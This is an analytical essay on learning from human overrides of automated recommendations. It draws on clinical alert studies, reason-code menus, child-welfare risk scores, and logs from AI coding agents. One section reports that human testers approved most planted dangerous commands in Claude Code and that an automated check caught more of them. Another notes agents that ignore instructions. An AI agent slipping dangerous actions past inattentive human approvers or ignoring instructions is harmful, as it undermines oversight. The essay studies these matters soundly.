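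Between 2007 and 2009, staff at 36 organisations reported 32,592 medication errors, including near misses. The researchers drew a random 1% and removed the reports that did not concern medicines, which left 288. One researcher recoded these from the narratives, and the team compared her codes with the local coders'. Agreement was acceptable in 11 of 42 classes, by the undemanding standard of a kappa of 0.41 or more.

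A second researcher coded 96 of the same reports. The two researchers' agreement, measured by kappa, was at least 0.41 in 40 of the 41 classes for which they could calculate it.

| What the coders had to judge | Kappa, two researchers | Kappa, researcher and local coders |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss or actual error | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Type of error | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Severity of the outcome for the patient | 0.36 | 0.18 |
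| Communication as a contributing factor | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Working patterns as a contributing factor | 0.68 | 0.15 |

The local coders did reasonably well at classifying what had happened but badly at classifying why. All 11 acceptable classes concern the type of error or whether it was a near miss, and none of the ten classes about causes scored above 0.23. Even the two researchers did badly on severity, as did the managers and nurses who scored harm on other scales.

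Training and better instructions may not be enough to bring local coders up to the researchers' level. The two researchers worked in the same team and shared a theory of how errors arise. They clarified the instructions before they started, revised them after some kappas came out low, and then reviewed their own codes for the same 96 reports. The paper cites one set of kappas both as the reason for that revision and as the final result, so it is unclear how much the revision helped.

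The researcher found no report in the sample that named organisation or leadership as a cause, yet the two researchers' kappa for that class is 0.79, the same as for whether the report gave any cause at all. This is probably because coders could mark a cause as unknown, and much of their agreement was about which narratives did not mention a cause. If so, the kappas overstate how well the researchers agreed on the causes themselves.

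A low kappa also doesn't show which side was right. The local coders recorded fewer causes than the researchers did, although a nurse on the unit may have known things that were not in the narrative, and that extra knowledge should have led them to record more. Holmström and colleagues attribute the difference to the researchers' better understanding of how an organisation contributes to errors. For future studies, they still recommend trained coders who know the wards, since researchers may be too "academic" about everyday practice.

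The two Dutch coders who agreed fairly well on incident type had also begun by discussing reports together. Both results support using a few coders who work side by side and argue over cases. A short course for one nurse on each of HaiPro's 2,090 units would probably achieve much less.

### What the writer leaves out

The main objection to relying on narratives is that people leave things out of them too. In the HaiPro sample, only 137 of the 288 narratives (48%) mentioned the working conditions or any other contributing factor. Across all 32,592 errors, 18% had no known type.

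One of the better narratives concerns an 88-year-old man with a broken hip who was waiting for surgery. He received 6 mg of an opioid on a doctor's prescription, twice the recommended dose for an elderly patient. He stopped breathing and had to be moved to an observation unit. The reporter gave the time, dose and guideline, and wondered whether the same thing happened every day or every week without anyone noticing. But the account doesn't explain why the doctor prescribed so much.

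A menu of causes would have produced an answer, but possibly a guess. A better argument for narratives is that an analyst can call the reporter and ask. In the opioid case, the analyst could ask whether the doctor knew the patient's age, or whether the ordering software suggested 6 mg. ASRS analysts do this before they remove the reporter's name. HaiPro analysts can't, because its reports are anonymous from the start. An office that wants honest comments and the chance to ask about them would have to do what NASA does with ASRS and keep the reporter's name for a short time, hidden from the manager.

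A call can only recover what the reporter knows. No narrative in the Finnish sample mentioned organisation or leadership, and a nurse on the telephone might not have known that the hospital had cut its pharmacy staff. The caseworker can't say how the system matches documents either, but a reader who has seen several namesake cases may be able to work it out.

Calls also cost money. Billings put the cost of ASRS in 1997 at about $2 million for 35,000 to 40,000 reports a year, or $50 to $57 each. By 2016 it was receiving 91,970 reports a year, according to NASA (2017). Linda Connell, then its director, told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997. Her team of about ten part-time experts still reviewed every report within three days, but fully processed only 20% of them. Contacting the reporter is part of full processing, so most reporters weren't called back.

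Hospitals have fared worse. In *Patient safety reporting* (2016), Mitchell, Schuster and Smith found that patient-safety experts named poor analysis of reports and weak funding among the main problems. In The Health Care Blog's *Another Look* (2009), the physician Robert Wachter argued that incident reporting was the one lesson from aviation that medicine should not have copied. He estimated that his hospital received about 20,000 reports a year, each creating about 80 minutes of work, according to KevinMD's *Incident reports aren't very helpful* (2015). That comes to roughly 26,700 hours a year, or about 15 full-time jobs.

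Whether trained readers are practical therefore depends mostly on volume. A benefits office with 200 overrides a year could read every comment in a day, at two minutes each, and phone the staff who wrote the puzzling ones. If each of the nearly 300,000 overrides at the Veterans Affairs centres had come with a comment, reading them at one minute each would have taken about 4,900 hours, not counting follow-up calls. At that scale, software would have to do the first reading, or staff would need some code or count to choose which comments to read.

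## The case for learning from what the overseer did instead

People who favour this approach would rather record what overseers do than ask them to explain it. A prescriber who rejects a recommended drug can type "aware" and move on, but she still has to do something else for the patient, and the software can store that choice automatically. They think the interface should keep the system's proposal, the overseer's replacement and what happened afterwards.

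*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to medicine by treating each override as training data, whereas hospitals usually treat a high override rate as a defect to reduce. The approach borrows from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a chatbot on people's choices between two answers. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also chosen between two options. Her choice may be more informative than a chatbot rater's, because she is an expert, the patient is real, and the clinic can later see how the patient fared.

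The paper proposes a framework but does not test it. Its authors are at a company called Altitude and developed the ideas while working on a single live system. They write that validation is "underway".

### What the software would store

The central example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. Guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that cuts hospital stays for heart failure by about 26%. The system recommends starting one, but the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The proposed record has seven parts, and they would transfer fairly easily to the benefits office.

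| Part of the record | Heart-failure clinic | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Diagnoses, test results, current drugs | The claimant's file, including the payslip |
| Proposal | Start an SGLT2 inhibitor | Stop housing support |
| Response | Reject | Reject |
| Replacement | Refer to a cardiologist | Continue the payment |
| Person | Which clinician | Which caseworker |
| Setting | How the clinic is paid | Which office rules apply |
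| What followed | Any hospital stay within 90 days | The result of a later income check |

The setting matters because a clinic that charges per visit earns money from referrals, while a clinic paid for results loses by the delay.

The clinician only has to click accept, modify or reject. Singh and colleagues think even ten seconds of form-filling would be too much for someone who handles dozens of recommendations an hour. To find out what the clinician did instead of following a rejected recommendation, the software links the recommendation to the clinician's next action for the same patient. It adds the outcome weeks later.

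They consider modifications the most informative response. Suppose the office's system recommends cutting a claimant's housing support from €600 to €400 a month, and the caseworker sets it at €550. The record shows that she preferred €550 to €400, and suggests that some cut was right but €200 was too much. If the file held only "rejected", the developers could not tell whether she had wanted €550, €600 or €700.

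This works best where the options lie on a scale, as doses and payments do. It is harder to apply to a choice between starting a drug and calling a cardiologist, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between them. Even on a scale, the caseworker may have picked €550 because a smaller change doesn't need a supervisor's signature, rather than because they thought it was the right amount.

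### Five types of override

The framework sorts overrides into five types, each with its own remedy.

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the recommendation | What the override should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something the system doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking his tablets | The information the system takes in |
| Judgment | She has the same information but disagrees, for instance because the patient's potassium is too high | The system's ranking of treatments |
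| Workflow | She agrees but has no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing, so the developers leave it out of the training data |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's record of local rules |
| Capability | She has never started a patient on this drug and refers him to be safe | The system's estimate of her skill, and the help it offers her |

The context and judgment rows are the only ones in which the clinician thinks the recommendation is wrong for this patient. If a hospital retrained its system on all five types alike, it would be training the system on the effects of workload and office rules as well as on medicine.

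The list has no obvious place for a fault in the system. When the caseworker sees that the payslip belongs to another Daniel Reyes, the nearest type is context. The remedy for a context override is to give the system more information, but this system already had the date of birth. The way it matches documents needs to be fixed.

### When 35 of 50 doctors override sound advice

The capability type exists because of a failure that the paper calls suppression bias. Suppose 50 primary care doctors see the recommendation to start the heart drug. Fifteen start it, and 35 refer the patient to cardiology because they don't trust their own skill with the drug. A system that learns from the majority's choice would learn to recommend referral instead, although the original recommendation was sound and the 35 doctors needed help to carry it out.

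The proposed remedy gives more weight to skilled clinicians. In simplified form, the model is:

$$P(\text{refer}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R_{\text{refer}} - R_{\text{start}}]\big), \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 q$$

Here $R$ is the value the system has learned to give each option, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The clinician's skill in this area, $q$, runs from 0 to 1. (The paper writes it as κ, which is unrelated to Cohen's kappa.) In the model, a larger $\beta$ makes the clinician's choices follow the true values more closely.

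If every doctor has the same $\beta$, the system fits the 70% referral rate by setting $\beta\,[R_{\text{refer}} - R_{\text{start}}]$ to ln(35/15), or about 0.85. This value is positive, so referral gets the higher estimated reward.

When skill is included, $\beta$ is used twice, once inside the probability and once as a weight on each doctor's choice in training. Starting from a tie, each choice therefore pulls the estimate in proportion to $\beta^2$. In the paper, the unsure doctors have a skill of about 0.2. Suppose the other 15 have a skill of 0.9, and consider two invented settings for the constants.

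| Setting | Pull towards referral | Pull towards the drug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0 = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 1$ | 35 × 0.70² ≈ 17 | 15 × 1.40² ≈ 29 | The system keeps the recommendation |
| $\beta_0 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 0.5$ | 35 × 1.10² ≈ 42 | 15 × 1.45² ≈ 32 | The system drops it |

The correction thus works only if skill counts for enough, and the paper leaves both constants open.

A deeper difficulty is that the system estimates clinicians' skill from the same decisions it learns from. It rates a clinician as skilled if its current ranking of treatments predicts her choices well. Once it has learned from the 35 that referral is better, it rates them as skilled and the 15 who were right as unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would start with rough estimates of skill based on credentials and experience, then later discard any model whose preferred treatments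 are associated with worse results for patients.

That check is difficult because doctors may refer their sickest patients, so a hospital stay after a referral could be due to the illness rather than the delay. The paper says developers need statistical methods for separating cause from coincidence, but does not develop them.

The mistake can also go undetected. Once the system stops recommending the drug, doctors have nothing to accept or override, so no new decision can show that the system was wrong. The override rate even falls, which looks like progress. The paper suggests occasionally showing dropped recommendations again and auditing what the system no longer proposes.

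### What child-welfare workers did with faulty scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence that overrides can be informative even when no reason is given. Call workers there decide whether a report of suspected child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marks some of the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, though a worker can still decline one with a supervisor's approval.

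For a time the tool showed some wrong scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017.

Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the tool had underestimated the risk, and about 30% otherwise. They seem to have been responding to real differences between the cases, because social workers later offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in that range, but in only 15% of the others.

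Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. Overestimates below the highest scores made little difference to their decisions.

A single override was still weak evidence of a fault. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones, so an overridden label was only about 1.26 times as likely to be mistaken as mandatory labels overall (0.43 / 0.34). If 10% of the labels were mistaken, about 13% of the overridden ones would be. Researchers could see the pattern only once they had thousands of decisions and could work out what the scores should have been. Someone with only the override log would have seen workers sometimes disagreeing with the tool, as the county had always expected.

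The outcomes were also incomplete. Social workers visited only families that call workers had referred for investigation, so the visits could not reveal cases that call workers had wrongly turned away.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they heard the calls and could open the county's records themselves. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't separate these explanations.

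### What coding tools log

AI coding agents now produce far larger records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers were early adopters and may not be typical. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In about another 46%, they let it finish and then objected by correcting it, rejecting the work or reporting a failure.

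The dataset also records what happened to the code. About 59% of what the agents wrote survived into the version that the developer saved. Developers discarded about 30%, and the agents rewrote 8%, typically after a complaint. Developers rewrote less than 3% by hand. So a replacement made by the expert, the most informative response in the medical framework, is rare here.

The tools' standard logs contain much less than these transcripts. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code records each permission decision as "accept" or "reject", along with whether a person or an automatic rule made it. The entry has no field for a reason or a replacement, and it includes the rejected command only if the organisation turns on detailed logging. Closing the prompt without answering counts as a rejection. Older versions also logged some technical failures as user refusals, so a count of rejections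 could include cases where nobody made a decision.

OpenAI's Codex separates approved, denied and aborted actions, according to the blog post *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). Google's coding tool comes closer to the medical proposal. A code change (Gemini CLI, 2025) added "accept", "reject" and "modify" to the tool's logs "to better understand user intent", since a user can reject an action that would have succeeded. A dashboard from the monitoring company Coralogix also counts automatic acceptances separately.

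Few developers seem to use such logs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Acceptances are a particularly poor guide to what people think. In the same survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, so a system trained on the other testers' acceptances would learn to treat dangerous commands as acceptable.

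Anthropic ran that study to support a change to Claude Code. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have by default let an automated check decide on each action. The check stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands, so the change may well be safer. But people now make fewer of these decisions themselves, so a learning system would have fewer overrides to learn from.

Some evidence suggests recorded objections can teach a system something reusable. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded coding sessions. For each session, a program inferred what the user had wanted and what had made them accept or reject the agent's work. The researchers then ran new agents with each simulated user, telling one to avoid the actions the real user had objected to and another to repeat them. The agent that avoided them won 66.3% of the comparisons,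 against the 50% expected by chance. With three simpler kinds of simulated user, it won between 51% and 56%.

The result supports keeping full records, but it doesn't support recording users' actions instead of their words. The program read everything the users had typed, including their explanations of what was wrong. In about half of the runs, its simulated user also asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

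### One action, several causes

The weak point of learning from actions is that people often override a system for reasons other than disagreement, as the plant operator did when ignoring the pump warning. A clinician's decision to refer the heart patient to cardiology could belong to any of the five types in the table, and the log entry would be the same each time.

Users often interrupt coding agents for reasons other than dissatisfaction with their work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user was supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the task. So at least 19% of the interruptions were not complaints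 about Claude's work.

The interruption rate can mislead too. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users were also more willing to let it act without approval. An office whose rate nearly doubled as its staff grew more confident might wrongly conclude that the agent had got worse.

Explicit rejections are no easier to interpret. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 17,500 suggestions that developers had rejected from CodeRabbit, an AI code review tool. Of these, 58% were invalid, and the other 42% were valid but did not fit the way those developers worked. A system that treated every rejection as proof of an error would be wrong about two times in five.

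The researchers could make that distinction because they had the developers' feedback, which is often missing. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 67.9% of the rejected pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) in its sample. It had to label the reason for those rejections "unknown", even though the records showed exactly what had been proposed and refused.

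A full recording of the session can make up for some of this. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that helps coding agents recover from mistakes. Its developers had users' "Like" and "Dislike" clicks, and they read hundreds of disliked sessions by hand. This gave them a good idea of what had gone wrong, such as agents ignoring instructions or repeating themselves endlessly. But reading sessions is slow, just as reading comments is, and sessions are longer.

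Knowing who rejected a suggestion also helps in inferring why. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), core developers, who know a project best, accounted for 72% of the cases in which someone rejected an AI reviewer's comment because the design was intentional, but only 48% of those in which the suggestion was incorrect. The medical framework uses the same kind of clue, because clinicians don't label their overrides and software has to infer the type of each one. Its classifier would use how close the replacement is to the proposal, what the clinician usually does and what skilled colleagues do in similar cases.

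Comparing doctors with their colleagues could lead the system to discount the most valuable objections. If 85% of skilled clinicians accept a recommendation that one doctor rejects, the classifier is more likely to attribute her rejection to a lack of skill. But she may have noticed a rare problem that the others missed, and the system would still give her objection less weight and offer her a checklist.

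To reduce such mistakes, Singh and colleagues would also get the classifier started with reasons that clinicians pick from a short list, where the interface collects them. Their sample entries include "patient preference", "institutional protocol" and "not comfortable initiating". A doctor might hesitate to choose the last, since the same system would show supervisors which clinicians have skill gaps.

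## Whether a chosen reason says what the objector meant

Supporters of all three approaches would use reason codes. People who favour short lists would count them, people who favour comments would use them to find the comments worth reading, and Singh and colleagues would use them to start training their classifier. All of these uses become less reliable if people often pick a code that doesn't match their reason.

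Researchers can rarely tell from a stored reason code alone whether it matches what the person meant. They have to compare it with something else, such as the patient's chart, a comment by the same person, or what the person did next. None of these is fully reliable. For example, the chart may leave out something the doctor knew, and a comment can be as vague as a reason chosen from a menu.

### Reasons that did not fit the alert

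*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of drug-interaction alerts from ten American healthcare organisations. Prescribers overrode 2,825,785 alerts (91%) and chose a coded reason for 2,010,806 of them. The menus of reasons had between 3 and 100 options. The researchers found 177 different reasons across the ten sites and sorted them into 12 categories, six of which appear below.

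| Category | Overrides | Share of stated reasons | Sites with such an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 795,990 | 39.6% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 411,782 | 20.5% | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 365,734 | 18.2% | 9 |
| Not related to drug interactions | 84,911 | 4.2% | 7 |
| See comments | 8,387 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Error in data | 2,841 | 0.1% | 2 |

The top three categories make up 78% of the stated reasons, but that figure probably depends heavily on the menu at one site, which supplied 1,335,764 reasons, about two thirds of the total. That site was one of two that required a reason for every override. Half the sites had no option for monitoring, so a prescriber there who planned to order a blood test had to pick another option or leave the reason blank.

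The 84,911 overrides in the fourth row show the problem most clearly. When warned that two drugs might interact, these prescribers chose reasons that did not address the warning, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant" or "Barrett's esophagus", a condition of the gullet. Such reasons made up 89 of the 177. Many sites used one list of reasons for every type of medication alert, and some had software that did not allow separate lists.

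Some of these answers may have been sensible. "Will cancel the NSAID" is a reasonable reply to a warning that this type of painkiller interacts with a blood thinner, though the researchers filed it as unrelated. But the 4.2% could also be far too low an estimate of careless choices, because a person who clicks at random will often hit a relevant option. If a third of the options on a menu are irrelevant, random clickers will choose an irrelevant one a third of the time, so 4% irrelevant choices would imply about 12% random ones. Someone who always clicks the top option would add nothing to the 4.2% if that option happened to be a relevant one, such as "will monitor".

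Other menus include an option that is nearly always true but gives the reader almost no information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two hospitals in Saudi Arabia with an eleven-option menu. Staff chose "physician approved override" for 43% of all overridden alerts, or about 70% of those given a reason from the menu. The text box was no more informative, since 68% of the 13,461 typed entries were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

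### Checking "will monitor" against the chart

When Russ and colleagues replaced a text box with a menu, prescribers gave more acceptable reasons, but the trial could not show whether the prescribers meant them. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, looked for evidence in patients' charts. They randomly selected 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates at 36 primary care practices in Massachusetts. These clinicians may have been more careless than their colleagues.

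The software required clinicians to choose from five options. They chose only "will monitor as recommended" for 218 of the 496 overrides. The researchers judged 121 of these overrides clinically appropriate and searched the charts for the promised test, allowing, for example, two weeks for a digoxin level and twelve weeks for a muscle enzyme. They found the test in only 43 of the 121 cases (36%).

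The other 78 choices may still have been sincere. A clinician may have meant to order the test and forgotten, or the patient may have had it at a clinic outside the network. But forgetting is a weaker excuse here than at most hospitals, because the software also let clinicians order follow-up tests when they overrode the alert. Only one of the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied had override reasons that let prescribers act on a precaution directly, and only for a few interactions.

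The charts gave more support to the code "patient has already tolerated combination". In 63 of 78 cases (81%), enough time had passed for the newer drug to build up fully in the patient's body. In some of the other charts, the researchers found no sign that the patient had taken the two drugs together before. They suspect some clinicians picked whichever code would let them continue with the order.

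Whether the chart showed the intended action also seems to depend on who chose the code. Across all the appropriate overrides, it did for 33 of 34 by medical assistants, 49 of 59 by nurses and 67 of 143 by staff physicians. The three groups probably handled different prescriptions, so these rates aren't directly comparable.

Doctors' coded reasons did much better in a study summarised in Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010). Doctors could record a medical exception when a patient should not receive care that a quality measure called for. They recorded 650 exceptions in seven months, 36 of which had no medical reason. A panel of colleagues judged 94% of the remaining 614 appropriate.

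Two differences from the Massachusetts study may explain much of the gap. Colleagues reviewed these doctors' exceptions and sent feedback on bad ones, which gave the doctors a reason to be careful. The doctors were also mostly describing the patient's present condition, whereas "will monitor" is a promise about future care. However, the panel judged whether the exception was medically sound, and a doctor can choose a sound reason that isn't their real one.

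### What people mean by "other"

Most menus include an "other" option for reasons their designers didn't foresee. The clinicians in Massachusetts chose it 98 times. They were asked on the form to explain, but did so only 18 times.

The 18 explanations include reasons that none of the menu's named options covered. In six cases another clinician had recommended the drug, in four the patient no longer took one of the two drugs, and in three the clinician had already told the patient not to take them together.

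Slight and colleagues found a likely reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the 80 blank answers. In 47 cases, the patient had previously been prescribed both drugs. If that was the reason, the clinician could have chosen "patient has already tolerated combination" from the same menu. Many of the clinicians who left the box blank therefore probably had a suitable option and didn't look for it, while those who typed something mostly had a reason that the menu lacked.

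Menu designers could learn a lot from the few people who choose "other" and explain why. But adding the missing options would probably not reduce the use of "other" by much if most people who choose it are in a hurry.

The four cases in which the patient no longer took one of the drugs matter most for AI oversight. In those cases the alert relied on an outdated medication list, much as the benefits system relied on the wrong Daniel Reyes's payslip. A manager who saw only the codes could not have told these four faults apart from 94 other uses of the code "other".

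Comments attached to such codes can also be hard to share. Wright and colleagues chose not to collect free text from their ten sites because they had previously found patients' private details, and sometimes passwords, in it.

### A menu with no way to say the alert was wrong

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of codes and comments. At 15 primary care clinics, an alert notified doctors that a patient with chronic kidney disease had high blood pressure, and proposed a drug. It appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, and the doctor had to accept it, postpone it to the next visit or override it with a reason from a list. Doctors overrode it 742 times.

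| Reason chosen | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Other | 81 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |

Every named option is a plan to do something later, so the menu gave doctors little else to choose. A reader of the codes would still conclude that doctors had a follow-up plan in 89% of cases, and would find no one who thought the alert was wrong. Samal and colleagues interpreted the three most common codes in roughly this way, as a sign that doctors understood the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to delay.

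The doctors also typed 98 comments, and many are objections. One wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning the patient had once had a dangerous swelling reaction to the type of drug proposed. Others wrote "Does not have CKD", "home BP excellent" and "Not PCP", the last from someone who wasn't the patient's regular doctor. Another wrote "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". BPA is the software's name for such an alert.

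These comments require different fixes. The hospital might need to correct an allergy record, check how the alert identifies kidney disease, send the alert to another doctor or show it later in the visit. Even "Does not have CKD" could mean either that a laboratory result was wrong or that the doctor used a different definition of the disease from the alert's, which relied only on laboratory values.

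The comments don't show how many of the 661 stated plans concealed an objection. The paper gives examples for each theme but no counts, and doctors who type comments may be unusually annoyed. Many of the plans were probably honest, because the alert appeared before the doctor had spoken to the patient. "Never met him yet," one doctor complained. In the wider trial, patients whose doctors saw the alert were also more likely than the comparison group to receive care in line with its advice (49.9% against 34.6%). Doctors signed few of the proposed orders inside the alert, so some must have acted on the advice later.

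Doctors could also choose "remind me next visit", which required no justification. They did so in 182 cases, and the researchers suspect that some used it to avoid giving a reason.

But comments can be as hard to interpret as codes. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examined 560 typed reasons from 50 clinicians in Chicago, who knew that colleagues could read them in the chart. The reasons averaged 29 characters. Some clinicians typed just "anxiety" or "discussed", and a common entry was some version of "benefits outweigh risk", which is already on many menus. Three physicians who read the reasons without the rest of the chart could not judge the clinical appropriateness of 65% of them.

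### When "inaccurate" has two meanings

People who maintain a system especially want to be able to trust the codes used to report faults in it. Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, tested one such code in six intensive care units at a large American hospital. The menu had six reasons, including "Inaccurate warning", and clinicians could also override an alert without giving a reason.

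Clinicians chose "Inaccurate warning" for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%). A pharmacist and a research assistant reviewed the 93 of these that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions, using the patients' charts and criteria set in advance. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.87).

| Type of alert | Overrides examined | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 30 | 21 |
| Allergy | 48 | 40 |
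| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 61 |

There is a good case for using the code as a pointer, because the reviewers found faults that the hospital could fix. One patient's recorded allergy to heparin, a blood thinner, also covered the salt water it came in, so an order for potassium chloride in salt water set off an alert. Another patient's seafood allergy was recorded as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. Clinicians also seem to have chosen the code on purpose. Even its most frequent user, a resident who picked it 24 times, used it for only 39% of their overrides.

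The code is nearly useless as a measure of how many alerts are faulty, because only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts ever chose it. If just a tenth of the 26,501 overridden alerts were faulty, clinicians would have flagged only about 10% of the faults, even if all 268 uses of the code were correct. So a type of alert that nobody marks as inaccurate could still be wrong most of the time.

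The overall success rate of 66% is also less impressive given that Slight and colleagues found 68% of their overrides appropriate without selecting for any code. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different alerts and criteria, but the intensive care study had no comparison group of its own. An auditor who picked overrides at random might have found nearly as many appropriate ones. An appropriate override also doesn't prove that the alert was faulty, since a doctor can have good reasons to depart from an accurate warning.

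The zero for drug interactions may be due more to a difference in definition than to 15 mistakes. The reviewers judged an override inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. By that standard, hardly any interaction warning is inaccurate. Their example of an inaccurate warning is one about an antacid when the patient gets the antibiotic ciprofloxacin through a vein, since the two drugs interact only if the patient swallows both. Most of the 15 alerts concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. A resident whose patient was already on a heart monitor may have chosen "Inaccurate warning" to mean "not a danger here".

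Rehr and colleagues raise this possibility themselves but could not settle it, because they did not interview the clinicians and the software did not allow a comment alongside a code.

In 30 of the 40 appropriate allergy overrides, the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. The hospital's list of reasons also included "Patient tolerated before", though the options varied with the type of alert. If both codes were on the screen, both were true, and counting either one alone would have missed some of these cases.

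It would make sense for the benefits office to read every case marked "inaccurate", since there would be few and some would lead to a fix. But somebody would have to act on the findings. At the hospital, staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries before the patient left intensive care.

### When the same caseworker gives two accounts

In most of these hospital studies, the researchers compared a clinician's code with someone else's judgment. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compares two records made by the same person. Child-welfare caseworkers in Washington State scored each family from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk) on a standard form called WARM, and they also wrote case notes. An earlier research team had coded the notes from 2,000 cases, so Saxena and colleagues could check whether the scores and the notes agreed.

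| Risk factor | Form shows no risk, as a share of cases where the notes describe one | Form shows moderate risk or more, as a share of cases where the notes describe none |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | not reported |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Difficult behaviour by the child | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect itself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

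This is evidence about structured ratings in general, since the caseworkers were not overriding a computer. It still matters for AI oversight because developers have used such ratings to build the risk tools that caseworkers now oversee.

Saxena and colleagues warn that the percentages don't measure the form's accuracy, because the form was meant to estimate the long-term chance of further abuse, whereas caseworkers concentrated on whether the child was in danger now. In their example, a caseworker finds that a child was sexually abused. The form correctly shows high risk, and the notes correctly record no continuing risk, because the child's main carer has stepped in.

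The 45% in the last row may have a similar explanation. No baby can protect itself, so a caseworker could reasonably give a high score to a baby who was safe. Other mismatches could arise because the caseworker wrote the notes at a different time or the researchers who coded the notes misread them.

The notes are not necessarily the better record either. Moon, Saxena and colleagues tried to predict which children at another agency would not return to their birth parents in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024). Their best model based on risk scores identified 17% of these children, and a model based on the topics in caseworkers' notes identified 36%. Tossing a coin would have identified half, though with many false alarms. The notes seem to contain something that the scores lack, but neither predicts the outcome well.

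Codes in hospital incident reports also sometimes contradict the narratives. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* examined 388 reports that staff had coded as "no harm" and found physical or psychological harm in the narratives of 107 of them (28%). The researchers attribute this partly to different ideas of what counts as harm and partly to people explaining and justifying medication errors afterwards.

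### Telling the causes apart

At least four things can separate a code from what the person meant, and each has a different remedy.

| Cause | Possible example | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| No option fits | A doctor thinks the patient has no kidney disease but can choose only from plans | Add the missing option |
| One option is easiest | "Physician approved override" | Move or remove that option |
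| One option is easiest to defend | "Will monitor", with no test ordered | Keep individual choices from supervisors |
| Choosers and readers define the code differently | "Inaccurate warning" for a real but rare interaction | Show the definition next to the option |

The examples are only "possible" because the studies can't show which cause explains any of them. A doctor who clicks "will monitor" and orders no test may have wanted to look careful, or may have clicked the first option on the screen. Wright and colleagues could not test the second explanation because they had no data on how each site displayed its menu.

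An experiment in working offices could separate the causes. Researchers would randomly assign caseworkers different versions of the menu. Some would reorder the options, and others would add reasons taken from past comments, display definitions, or promise that supervisors would see only totals. Soon after a random sample of overrides, an interviewer from outside the office would ask the caseworker what had been wrong, if anything, and only then ask what she thought her chosen code meant. A coder who had not seen her choice would assign a code based on her answer.

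If the objector's explanation fits the reason code as she defines it but not as the coder does, the problem is the definition. If it doesn't fit even her own definition, the researchers would check which version of the reason-code menu makes codes and explanations match more closely.

The effect of order is the simplest to measure. Suppose a share $d$ of caseworkers always click the top option, and the rest choose by meaning. If a share $s$ of the rest would choose "data error", then

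$$P(\text{chosen when at the top}) = d + (1-d)s, \qquad P(\text{chosen when lower down}) = (1-d)s.$$

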